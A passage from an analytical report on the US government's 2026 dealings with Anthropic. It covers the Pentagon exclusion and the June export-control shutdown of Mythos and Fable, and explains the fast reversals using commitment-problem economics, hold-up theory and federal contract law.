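Open-weight models are a quicker but partial solution. A government that runs one on its own servers can keep using it whatever the US government decides. But the model will be somewhat less capable, and many of the leading open models are Chinese. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen also warned against relying on companies to keep releasing open models, and wanted Europe to have several developers of its own.

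In the short term, organisations can at least make a shutdown less disruptive. Dagens suggests using more than one supplier and keeping important systems easy to move. That would have worked well for most users in June, because less capable American models stayed available, but it would have helped much less for anyone who needed Mythos.

On 7 July the European Commission published an Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence. According to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026), the Commission admitted that companies develop the most advanced AI mainly outside the EU and that access to it often depends on opaque processes. Sevenard and Cook doubt that Europe can build at the speed and scale it needs, however good it is at writing rules.

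Businesses were less alarmed than politicians. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani of France's National Centre for Scientific Research said that most European companies still put productivity and performance ahead of sovereignty. The article also cites new partnerships between Google Cloud and two large European companies, Thales and Telefónica, but these date from May and so don't show how companies reacted to the shutdown.

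In November, an outage of Microsoft's Outlook and Teams during a meeting of EU leaders on AI in Dublin led Mistral, President Macron and some legislators to call again for less reliance on American technology (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft outage revives Europe's sovereignty push*). The June shutdown seems to have changed European politics faster than it changed the technology Europeans use.

### When the company shuts the door

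Developers also cut off whole groups of customers. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries abroad until September 2025, when Anthropic began refusing any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it does not serve. A Chinese-owned business in Singapore therefore lost access even if it had never broken Anthropic's usage policy.

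Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to help China's military or train competing models. Amodei said in February 2026 that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

This rule resembles Lutnick's letter. Both restrict access based on where users come from rather than what they do, and both can affect people who pose no danger. Anthropic's rule is narrower, and a company can check for itself whether the rule applies to it. But an excluded customer has no realistic way to regain access, because changing owners is much harder than fixing a privacy policy. The rule has also been stable. Unlike most of the government measures, it wasn't designed as a temporary response to a particular incident.

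### Is the speed peculiar to the United States?

Relations probably don't change as abruptly outside the United States, though they can change quickly. The president of Italy's Garante could block ChatGPT in a day, on his own signature, because the GDPR let him act before he finished investigating. Lutnick had similar freedom under export law. Wherever an official has broad power to act urgently and a company can switch off a service remotely, access can end overnight. It can resume nearly as quickly, because both sides usually want the service back and the company can change its software or terms within weeks.

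The process was more predictable outside the United States. The Garante named the articles of the law it thought OpenAI had broken and told the company how to get the ban lifted and where to appeal. The PIPC had inspected six other major AI services the year before, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so DeepSeek had reason to think it was facing a normal procedure. Anthropic had no such guidance or precedent on 12 June and had to negotiate with officials to find out what would satisfy them.

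The United States also has more ways to come into conflict with a developer, because it is the home government of most frontier companies, is one of their largest customers, and can stop their exports. Italy could restrict access only for users in Italy, whereas the US government made a model unavailable worldwide with a single letter.

This comparison rests on very few cases. Only two outside the United States, Italy with ChatGPT and South Korea with DeepSeek, include both a break and a return, and both were about privacy. Officials may be less willing to publish their reasons and conditions when the danger is a cyberattack. In none of the foreign cases did a government punish a supplier over the terms of a military contract, so we cannot tell from them whether another country would have treated Anthropic as the Pentagon did.

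## Why is it hard for either side to keep a promise about access?

A government and a developer may both want a lasting arrangement and still be unable to rely on each other's word. Economists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a promise, but one of them will later have the reason and the power to break it. If the other side foresees this, it invests less in the relationship or stays out of it. Economists developed the theory by studying factories, copper mines and royal debts, and parts of it explain dealings over AI quite well.

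### Gaps in the contract

No contract for a frontier model can list everything a government might do with it. The economist Oliver Williamson thought this was true of all complex contracts, because people cannot foresee and describe every situation. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) assumed that most people do what they say most of the time, but he expected trouble when something unforeseen happens, the stakes are high, and the two sides cannot easily replace each other.

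Partners often become hard to replace because of what they have invested. An investment is "specific" if it would lose value in any other use. Oliver Hart, another Nobel laureate, gave the bank UBS the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. At first, many power companies could compete to build there. Once one of them has built, the mine and the plant have to deal with each other, and either can demand better terms by threatening to stop trading. Economists call this hold-up.

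Once a developer has spent months getting security clearance and adapting a model to classified networks, the government can take advantage of that investment to demand better terms, which economists call hold-up. The developer can do the same once the government has built the model into its systems and trained its staff to use it.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked who decides when a contract does not cover a situation. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and then wants more. If the contract does not mention another print run, the printer decides whether to do one, because the printer owns the press. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right of control. The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about a similar right. An "all lawful uses" term lets the government decide about every lawful use the contract does not mention,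 while a usage policy reserves some of those decisions for the developer.

In Grossman and Hart's model, two managers invest, find out what they need from each other, and then bargain, splitting the gain from agreement equally. Let B′ be what a little more investment adds to a manager's benefit, after its cost. For the two managers together, the best investment is the one at which B′ is zero under the deal they will eventually make. But each manager chooses the investment at which

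½ B′(if talks fail) + ½ B′(if they agree) = 0.

Talks never fail in this model, but the possibility of failure affects investment because it determines how much each manager can get in the bargain. Managers may invest too little or too much. Grossman and Hart note that Grout (1984) found a similar distortion in a simpler case, where both sides can see what was spent but cannot sign a binding contract.

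### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a firm can spend 60 to integrate its model into a government's systems. The integration is worth 100 to the government and nothing to anyone else, so the two sides together would gain 40.

If the two sides don't set a price until the work is finished, the firm will already have spent its 60 and can't get it back by walking away. They therefore bargain over the full 100. If they split it equally, the firm gets 50 and loses 10. The firm foresees this and doesn't invest, so the government doesn't get the system it wanted.

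A price of 75, fixed in advance, would leave the firm with a profit of 15 and the government with a gain of 25. But the government may be able to cancel without paying. If it cancels with probability p, the firm expects to receive 75(1 − p), which covers its cost of 60 only if p is at most 20 per cent. If the government also promises to pay 45 on cancellation, the firm expects to receive 75(1 − p) + 45p, and it will invest as long as p is at most 50 per cent.

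| Arrangement | What the firm receives | When it invests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price bargained afterwards | 50 | Never |
| Fixed price, no cancellation payment | 75, or nothing if the government cancels | Chance of cancellation at most 20% |
| Fixed price, with a cancellation payment | 75, or 45 if the government cancels | Chance of cancellation at most 50% |

The payment also makes the threat of cancellation less useful. Without it, the government could wait until the firm had invested, then threaten to cancel and bargain the price down from 75 to 50. If the payment is in place, the firm would still have 45 if the talks failed, and splitting the gain from an agreement equally would bring its total to 95, so the government would do better to keep to 75.

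The government has to be willing to offer the payment. If a cancelled system is worthless to the government, its expected gain is 25(1 − p) − 45p, where p is the probability that it cancels. This is positive only when p is below about 36 per cent. A government that thinks it is more likely than that to cancel should refuse these terms, so its response gives the firm some evidence of how likely it thinks cancellation is.

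The firm can also use hold-up against the government. Suppose the government already depends on the firm's model and would have to pay 30 to switch to another supplier. The firm can press it for up to 30 before it would rather switch, either through a higher price or through a restriction that the government would pay up to that much to avoid. If a second supplier were already cleared and connected, switching might cost only 5. The government would then have reason to spend up to 25 on keeping the second supplier ready, if it expected the first to use all its leverage. A restriction that the firm sincerely believes in would burden the government just as much as the same restriction imposed out of greed.

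### The obsolescing bargain

Governments have an advantage over ordinary customers because they can change the law as well as the price. Raymond Vernon, who studied multinational companies, called the result an "obsolescing bargain" in 1971. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, quotes his version of what governments ask once a company has arrived, "What have you done for me lately?" Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain how the bargain changes in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. A mining company can choose among countries, so a government offers it generous terms. Once the mine is dug, the company cannot move it. If profits are higher than expected, the government starts to think it gave too much away, and local firms may by then have learned to do the work. The government therefore raises taxes, adds conditions or seizes the mine.

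Companies can protect themselves to some extent by building up allies. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built up allies in Chile and abroad and got nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American company, had no such allies in Chile and got nothing.

Outside mining and oil, the evidence for Vernon's theory is weaker. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Governments did sometimes gain power over time, particularly where the technology was mature. Where the technology was still changing, the bargain shifted in the government's favor very slowly, and the company's power could even grow. Eden and her colleagues explain that a government stays interested in having a company there if the company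 keeps bringing new technology.

The NSA's adoption of Mythos during the Pentagon's phase-out of Claude suggests that this fits frontier AI better than the copper mine does. But a developer has this protection only while its next model is better than its competitors'.

*Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* (Sauvant and Wells, 2021) argues that international investment agreements now also shield foreign investors from being forced to renegotiate. But these agreements generally protect foreigners, so an American developer cannot normally use one against the US government. A mining company with a dispute in Chile also had a home government to turn to and mines in other countries, while a developer in a dispute with its home government has most of its staff and its legal headquarters within that government's reach. Vernon came to expect more conflict of this kind, and in his last book, published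 in 1998, he saw home governments demanding more from their own multinationals, as Eden points out.

### Why a well-meaning government breaks its word

A government may break a promise even if it wants only what is best for the public. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives patents as an example. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage them to invent. Once the invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it. A government that always did what was best at the moment would cancel the patent, and inventors who expected this would not have bothered to invent.

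Their other example is a flood plain where a government would prefer that nobody built houses. It says it will not pay for flood defences, but people know that once there are enough houses, it will build the defences anyway, so they move in. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan beforehand is no longer the best action when the time comes. By then people have acted on their expectations, and the government treats what they did as fixed. Kydland and Prescott stress that this can happen even when a policymaker thinks carefully about the whole future, because the policymaker has no reason to consider how expectations of today's choice affected people's earlier decisions.

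A government could easily have reason to break a promise about jailbreaks. Suppose it promised that any developer who reported a serious flaw could keep its model on sale while fixing it. That would encourage developers to look for flaws and report them. But an alarming report would give officials good reason to want the model withdrawn at once. Developers who expected this might search less hard or report later.

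Developers' promises can fail in the same way. A company loses little by agreeing in January to give the government 30 days with its next model before release. If a competitor launches a better model in June, the company loses customers every day it waits, and it can back out if the arrangement is voluntary.

A change of government makes promises about access even harder to rely on. Kydland and Prescott observe that a new administration affects people's expectations immediately, before its officials have done anything. A developer therefore has to consider how long the officials who made a promise will stay in office.

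The obvious remedy is a binding rule, such as a law against building on the flood plain. The best objection to such a rule for frontier AI is that nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, so a government that had given up all power to stop a release might regret it badly. It could keep an exception for emergencies, but someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency, and developers would again depend on that person's judgement.

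### How governments have made their promises believable

Kings had this problem when they borrowed money, because lenders could not easily force them to repay. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, explain that a ruler can win lenders' trust by building a record of keeping promises or by accepting rules that make promises hard to break.

Reputation gives a king a reason to repay, because defaulting makes it harder to borrow again. But this incentive predictably fails when he is fighting for survival in a war and cares more about money now than about loans in ten years, or when he can find another lender. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances.

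When a government buys AI, a second supplier protects it from hold-up but also gives it less reason to keep its promises to the first. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic partly because OpenAI was ready to sign.

England solved this problem by restricting the king. In 1604–5 the Crown borrowed £111,891, due in a year, and it still owed £20,363 at the end of 1609. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and judges became independent of the Crown. Parliament represented wealthy people, who would lose money if the Crown defaulted. Between 1688 and 1697, government borrowing rose more than tenfold. England needed the money because it was at war with France for most of that time, but earlier kings had also needed money and often had to threaten people into lending it. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had become more confident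 of being repaid.

Telephone companies are a closer comparison for AI developers, because they are private businesses that depend on decisions by regulators. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared privatised telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many kinds of regulation could work well, as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. *The Institutions of Regulation* distinguishes these restraints from rules on matters such as prices and market entry, which have their full effect only after a country has limited its regulators' discretion and found a way to settle disputes. By that reasoning, whether an official can ignore the time limit on government testing of a model should matter more to developers than whether the limit is 14 days or 30.

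Not all of these restraints have to be strong. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, attribute Britain's success to its courts' tradition of upholding contracts, supported by several weak safeguards that reinforced one another. The arrangement could survive changes of regulators and officials.

Two parties can also build safeguards into their agreement. Williamson lists audits, disclosure, special procedures for disputes, and "hostages", which are things of value that a party loses if it breaks its word. The cancellation payment in the example above serves a similar purpose. When people have nothing better, they sometimes use odder methods, such as the curses Williamson mentions on Mesopotamian tablets from about 1750 BC. In these, a party to a treaty accepted childlessness and the loss of its country if it failed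 to send troops.

### Two ways out of a federal contract

US courts do enforce contracts against the federal government, but the law gives the government exits that a private customer would not normally have.

Most federal contracts contain a "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the government end the contract whenever this is in its interest, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The practice grew out of wartime purchasing, when the army needed to stop buying weapons as soon as the fighting ended. The supplier usually gets paid for the work it has done and for reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit it expected from the rest of the contract. It can challenge the termination by showing that the government acted in bad faith, but this is hard to prove.

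How much protection this gives a developer depends on who paid for the integration. If the contract ordered and priced the work, the developer should recover much of its cost. If the developer spent its own money in the hope of later orders, it may recover little, as in the version of the example with no cancellation payment. Some multiyear federal contracts offer more protection through a cancellation charge, which covers the supplier's unrecovered start-up costs up to an agreed ceiling.

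The government's other way out of a contract is the sovereign acts doctrine. The government makes contracts like any business, but it also makes laws, and a new law may prevent it from doing what it promised. Under this doctrine, it does not have to pay damages if the act that prevented it was "public and general." In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man had bought silk from the army and lost money when the government's railway administration stopped silk shipments by freight. The Supreme Court ruled that the government did not owe him for the delay.

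The court set limits on this defence in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones. In return, they promised to let the buyers count an accounting item called supervisory goodwill towards their required capital. In 1989 Congress passed a law that largely ended this treatment. The change left several buyers suddenly short of capital, and regulators seized some of them.

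Seven of the nine justices held that the government had broken its contracts and was liable for damages, though they did not agree on all the reasons. In the main opinion, Justice Souter refused to treat the law as a general act for this purpose, because it had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own promises. He also read those promises as an agreement about who would bear the cost if the rules changed. Congress could still change the rules, but the government had to pay the institutions that had relied on its promises.

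This suggests that the government can promise a developer money much more easily than it can promise to leave the rules alone. US courts are reluctant to find that the government has contracted away its power to make law unless the contract says so unmistakably. They are more likely to enforce a contract that clearly makes the government pay the cost of a new restriction. If Lutnick's letter of June 2026 had broken a federal contract, the government would also have struggled to defend it as a general act, because it named two models from one company. But the *Winstar* ruling came seven years after the law that caused the losses, and a developer's model would be obsolete long before seven years had passed.

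### Where the theory fits AI poorly

A coal mine may operate for decades, but developers replace their best models within months, so an investment in one particular model quickly loses value whether or not anyone breaks a promise. Hold-up is still possible because some of the work lasts longer, such as security clearances and the connections between a model and military software. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude was real, but it was mostly gone within about six months.

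In the worked example, the integration is worth nothing elsewhere, but a developer's largest investment is in the model itself, which it can sell to millions of other customers. A government that only threatens to stop buying therefore has little power over the developer. The government put much more pressure on Anthropic by interfering with its other customers, through the supply-chain designation and the export letter. Hold-up theory is about a buyer and a seller, so it leaves out most of that power. Vernon's theory is more useful here because it accounts for the powers a government has that an ordinary buyer doesn't.

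The greatest difficulty is that the two sides may not be arguing about money. Grossman and Hart assume that both sides have the same information and can bargain without cost, so they always reach a deal, and the only damage is to their earlier investments. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to reach a deal. Poor information may explain part of this, since each side misjudged what the other would do with the powers it wanted. But Anthropic also accepted the risk of heavy losses to keep its two limits, and Hegseth objected to a supplier having any veto. If neither side will give up its position at any price, no payment can settle the dispute. A cancellation payment would have covered some of Anthropic's losses, but the two sides would still have disagreed about who decides how the military uses a model.

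## Which institutional features make reversals fast?

Federal officials could cut off or restore Anthropic's access in a day because they had powers they could use with only a letter or a post. Those powers explain how officials acted so quickly but not why they acted, and their reasons differed between February and June. Some apparent changes of mind were different agencies holding different positions at the same time.

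### Four agencies and one company

CAISI belongs to Commerce but has its own column here because its dealings with Anthropic took a different course.

| 2026 | Pentagon | Commerce | CAISI | White House |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–5 March | Designates Anthropic and orders its products removed | Some offices remove its products | Keeps the 2024 testing agreement | President's ban on federal use applies |
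| 1–5 May | Signs up other suppliers for classified systems and keeps Anthropic out | Calls the revised testing agreement "ongoing" | Testing agreement continues | Senior officials have begun talks on Mythos |
| 12–19 June | Keeps Anthropic out, while the NSA uses Mythos | Requires licences for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Reviews Anthropic's fixes | Trump directs the restriction, then says Anthropic is no threat |
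| 2–3 September | Reaffirms the exclusion | Lutnick says he trusts Anthropic | No break reported | Has included Anthropic in briefings on its August framework |
| 20 November–3 December | Calls Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk | Has lifted its controls but may reimpose them | No break reported | Meets Anthropic and five other companies about the September accord |

Commerce and the White House changed course most often. The Pentagon did so only once, and CAISI never broke off its work. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was due to meet Amodei, according to *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026). On 5 June, *Anthropic-White House tensions ease, but AI firm still labeled a security ‘risk’* (Sunil, 2026) described relations as improving. A week later, Lutnick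 restricted the company's best models at Trump's direction, according to *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026). A week after that, Trump said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and was not a national security threat, according to *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (Bloomberg, 2026).

The September disagreement was not another reversal, because neither department had changed its policy that week. In an interview published on 2 September, Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic," and added that the company had "done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). The next day Emil Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry, as Curi reported. Lutnick was satisfied with how Anthropic had responded to the June controls, and Michael was right that one of the two designations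 was still in force. Even so, a company reading both statements would struggle to tell what the government as a whole thought of it.

### Which causes fit which changes?

This table compares the possible causes with the four main changes of course.

| Possible cause | February exclusion | April thaw | 12 June shutdown | Late-June restoration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split authority | No | Yes | No | No |
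| Powers that need only a letter or post | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary arrangements without exit rules | No | No | Yes | No |
| Personal disputes and staff turnover | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Sudden gains in capability | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rivals and partners | Partly | Yes, because Mythos had no rival | Yes | No |
| Changes made by Anthropic | No | No | Partly | Yes |

### Split authority

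Because agencies set much of their own policy, Anthropic could lose one agency's support and still win another's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had no say over military purchasing, but Axios reported that he worked with Wiles to bring the company back into talks.

But split authority explains contradictory signals much better than it explains sudden action, because Trump himself ordered the two sharpest breaks. He told every agency to drop Claude in February and directed Lutnick's action in June. Involving many agencies probably slowed the restoration, because their heads approved Anthropic's fixes one by one. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also describes a worsening clash between Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved.

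### Powers that need only a letter or a post

Agencies began obeying Trump's post of 27 February the same day, and Anthropic switched off its models within hours of Lutnick's letter. When an official can act this quickly, a decision made in anger or alarm takes effect before anyone has checked it.

Carrying out an exclusion can be much slower. Hegseth's original six-month deadline for removing Anthropic's products was 27 August. The Pentagon's March order moved it to 2 September, and a second order, dated 2 April, restarted the 180-day period, which moved it to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The second order also left out the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk", perhaps because Judge Lin had suspended one of the designations a week earlier. The Air Force did not issue its own order,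 which was less than a page long, until 21 May.

In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September. Within a month it told them to "stand by" instead, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A Pentagon official called the new guidance temporary and said the removal order was absolute.

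The June shutdown was faster mainly because Anthropic could switch off Fable for everyone from its own servers, while the Pentagon used Claude inside other companies' software. A contractor may not know which of its tools depend on Claude.

Officials may leave a restriction in place even when they could easily reverse it. Hegseth could presumably withdraw the surviving designation with a letter, as Lutnick withdrew the export controls, but he has not done so.

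### Voluntary agreements without exit rules

CAISI's testing agreements are not binding, yet they have outlasted every other arrangement in the first table. This suggests that loose agreements do not in themselves make relations unstable. The testing agreements were less likely to break down because neither side has publicly needed them to settle a dispute.

In June, Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Officials said the company had failed to "honor" the executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Both sides could have been sincere, because agencies had not yet written the framework that the order called for, and no document defined what counted as approval or when a developer had to withdraw a model.

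In February, the Pentagon had ordinary ways to end its contract with Anthropic but chose something harsher. On 5 June, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* notes that the memorandum allows waivers for pressing needs, such as the NSA's use of Mythos. The memorandum should make future breaks more predictable, but it may also make them more common.

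### Personal disputes and staff turnover

People on both sides blamed personalities. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company and the administration "speak in different languages". A White House official saw the same failure to communicate in the Pentagon dispute, though the official considered that dispute otherwise unrelated.

The best evidence for this explanation is that relations improved as Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, took a larger part in the talks. He spoke to Lutnick and Cairncross several times over the weekend of the shutdown. By September he was a headline speaker at a G20 meeting, where he praised a post by Trump about data centres. But Brown could also explain to government specialists, line by line, how the models behaved under stress, and Anthropic was changing its safeguards at the same time. One source told Axios that Amodei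 stayed involved throughout. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to Brown's manner and how much to the engineering.

Turnover among officials explains less of the speed, because some of the same people took both sides. Lutnick signed the June letter and also vouched for the company in September, and the president insulted Anthropic in February and praised it in June. Michael is a better example of turnover mattering, because the talks became difficult after he took over the Pentagon's AI work. But Hegseth wanted "any lawful use" in every supplier's contract, so the talks may have become difficult without Michael.

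Departures may have made mistakes more likely. By mid-June David Sacks had stepped back from daily work, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan and Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, were preparing to leave. Axios reported that Lind's departure would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. CAISI might have supplied some of that expertise, but it had lost its new director, Collin Burns, after four days.

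### Sudden gains in capability

Mythos pushed the government in opposite directions within ten weeks. In April, officials who had just shut Anthropic out found they needed it. "Panic set in," a former official told the New York Times. NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be much harder to repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. Lin's injunction had allowed civilian agencies to return to Anthropic, and Mythos gave them a reason to do so. NASA had cut off at least some access to Claude around the end of February, but by mid-April it was reportedly deploying Mythos, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

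By June, the same hacking ability made a possible jailbreak seem intolerable. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write that the crackdown began "almost by accident", when Amazon researchers were stress-testing Fable. The evidence was thin on the first day but improved afterwards. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but didn't make clear whether this was before Lutnick sent the letter. CAISI and the NSA then judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes.

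Officials may also have come to see less benefit in restricting one company. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, AI experts soon realised that other developers, including some in China, had similar abilities or would have them before long.

None of this explains what happened in February. The Pentagon was complaining about the terms on which it could use Claude, and the model had not become more dangerous that month.

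### Rivals and partners

While the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic in February, it was negotiating with three other leading developers, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said competitors' willingness to accept "all lawful" uses limited Anthropic's bargaining power.

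But the Pentagon did not have a replacement ready when it acted. In mid-March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Dependence on one supplier was part of the quarrel. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that defence leaders were shocked to realise how indispensable Anthropic had become. The prospect of soon having substitutes seems to have been enough for them to act.

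Comparing Anthropic's products gives a better test. Other models could eventually do Claude's work in intelligence analysis and coding, and the exclusion has largely held for those uses. In April nothing else on the market matched Mythos, and the NSA was allowed to use it on an "experimental" basis. The exemption came where the Pentagon had no substitute, although the NSA's separate responsibility for cyber defence may also have helped.

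The Pentagon has since made suppliers easier to replace. By 1 May it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. An official told the New York Times in August that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. This makes the military less dependent on any one supplier, but it also makes it easier to exclude another one.

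In June, Amazon reported a flaw despite its business ties with Anthropic. In principle, the public should want partners to do that. The problem was that officials issued the order so soon after the report.

### What Anthropic changed

Senior Pentagon officials told the New York Times that Anthropic first presented 25 pages of restrictions and narrowed them to two over several months, so its usage policy was not getting stricter before the February break. Because the two remaining restrictions were not new, the change that caused the conflict was the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop them.

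In February 2026, Anthropic made a large change to its safety policy by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, which were promises to stop whatever its competitors did. According to The Next Web, critics cited that decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The change does not explain the Pentagon's action, since the Pentagon wanted fewer limits. It could have mattered in June, when officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, because a standing promise to pause might have made it harder for the company to refuse. But no official is known to have raised the point, and a narrow jailbreak might not have triggered the old commitments.

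Anthropic's decisions about who could use its models contributed to the June crisis. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecoms company, and Anthropic had revoked its access without any threat of export controls. If the White House is right about the threat, the letter of 12 June was less sudden than it looked, and officials were already uneasy when Amazon called.

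Anthropic's changes mattered most in restoring access. Officials lifted the controls after the company retrained its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to new models.

### Retaliation, a failed contract or learning?

Political retaliation best explains why the February measures reached into contractors' private business. In Northeastern University's *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say*, Nada Sanders, a professor of supply chain management, called the government's response primarily retaliatory but also saw it as leverage over other companies. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, points to Amodei's refusal to seek the administration's favor as other technology executives have. The two courts disagreed about the motive.

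However, an administration set on punishing Anthropic probably would not have reopened talks in April or lifted the June controls after 18 days. Lutnick's comment, "They've done what we asked," could mean that the company earned better treatment by becoming more deferential, or that officials had asked for a technical fix and got one.

Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, gave Breaking Defense a simpler explanation, calling the affair "a contract issue that got out of hand". This fits the start of the February dispute, when both sides wanted final authority over uses the contract did not settle. It does not explain why civilian agencies also had to drop Claude, and it has little to do with June, when no federal contract was in dispute.

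OpenAI's experience also fits this reading poorly. Broadband Breakfast reported that the company publicly restated its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in July, a month after NSPM-11. It kept its contracts. But those limits mostly follow the government's own rules, so the Pentagon may not regard them as a veto.

The third possibility is that officials were learning as they went. Axios' *AI+* (2026) wrote in June that government and industry were "making up the rules in real time". This explanation fits the April thaw and the June fixes well but fits the Pentagon's conduct badly, because the department did not change its position even after government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than its rivals. Some officials had hoped NSPM-11 would give the department political cover to back down quietly, according to The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon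 feud* (2026). Instead, the department went on to defend the designation in court.

The most likely account combines all three. A contract dispute started the February break, a wish to punish or pressure Anthropic made it much wider, and the events from April to June were mostly hurried learning about a new kind of model. Some further evidence would help to test this:

| Evidence | If retaliation | If a failed contract | If learning |
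| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic accepts "all lawful uses" | The designation stays | The Pentagon lifts it | The result depends on tests of Claude |
| A politically friendlier supplier refuses a lawful military use | It keeps its contract | It loses its contract | The result depends on the risk |
| Another developer's equally capable model has a similar jailbreak | Officials treat it more gently | No prediction | Officials apply what they learned in June |
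| Internal records from before 27 February and 12 June | They dwell on politics and press coverage | They dwell on terms and substitutes | They contain technical assessments |

An interview in May gives an early hint about the first test. A New York Times reporter asked Michael whether Anthropic could do anything to regain the department's favour, and he replied, "not at the Department of War". Taken literally, that means even full agreement would not be enough. But it was a single remark, and Michael had tried to close a deal with the company in March.

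### How general is the pattern?

The sharpest reversals involve one company and one administration, so we cannot infer from them how governments and AI developers usually behave. OpenAI, Google and xAI have had steadier dealings with the Pentagon. Anthropic, which the Pentagon shut out, has had better relations with other governments. *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) described the state's new partnership with the company in late June, while Fable was still offline. California has been less warm to OpenAI, which the Pentagon uses. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its testing practices, and the case is still in court.

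Earlier administrations handled some similar breaks more calmly. In 2018 Google employees objected to Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to seek further work on it. Trope writes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that within three years Google had won other contracts with defence and intelligence agencies. Trope also notes that the Pentagon cancelled General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas's contract for the A-12 stealth aircraft in 1991, and that it usually keeps considering bids from large contractors after such a break. Google's case is only partly comparable, because Google left one project and did not try to limit how the Pentagon used a product it still supplied.

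The current administration has also reversed itself with a company it likes. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China one of the last AI chips the company was still permitted to sell there. That July, after Nvidia's chief executive met Trump in the Oval Office, the administration allowed the sales in return for a share of the revenue. This suggests that the speed of its reversals comes partly from how it makes decisions, not only from its quarrel with Anthropic.

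Anthropic may also have had more trouble because it faced several difficult questions first. Claude was the first model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Mythos was the first to alarm officials with its hacking ability. OpenAI received a gentler request when it was ready to release GPT-5.6, but by then officials had two weeks' experience with Fable, and OpenAI agreed to wait. Its milder treatment could be due to better relations, better timing or a more cooperative response.

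Quiet disputes are also missing from the record. An executive who criticised the August framework to the New York Times refused to be named for fear of angering officials, and military contractors have said little about the ban on Anthropic. Other developers may have had serious arguments with the government and given way before anyone outside heard about them.

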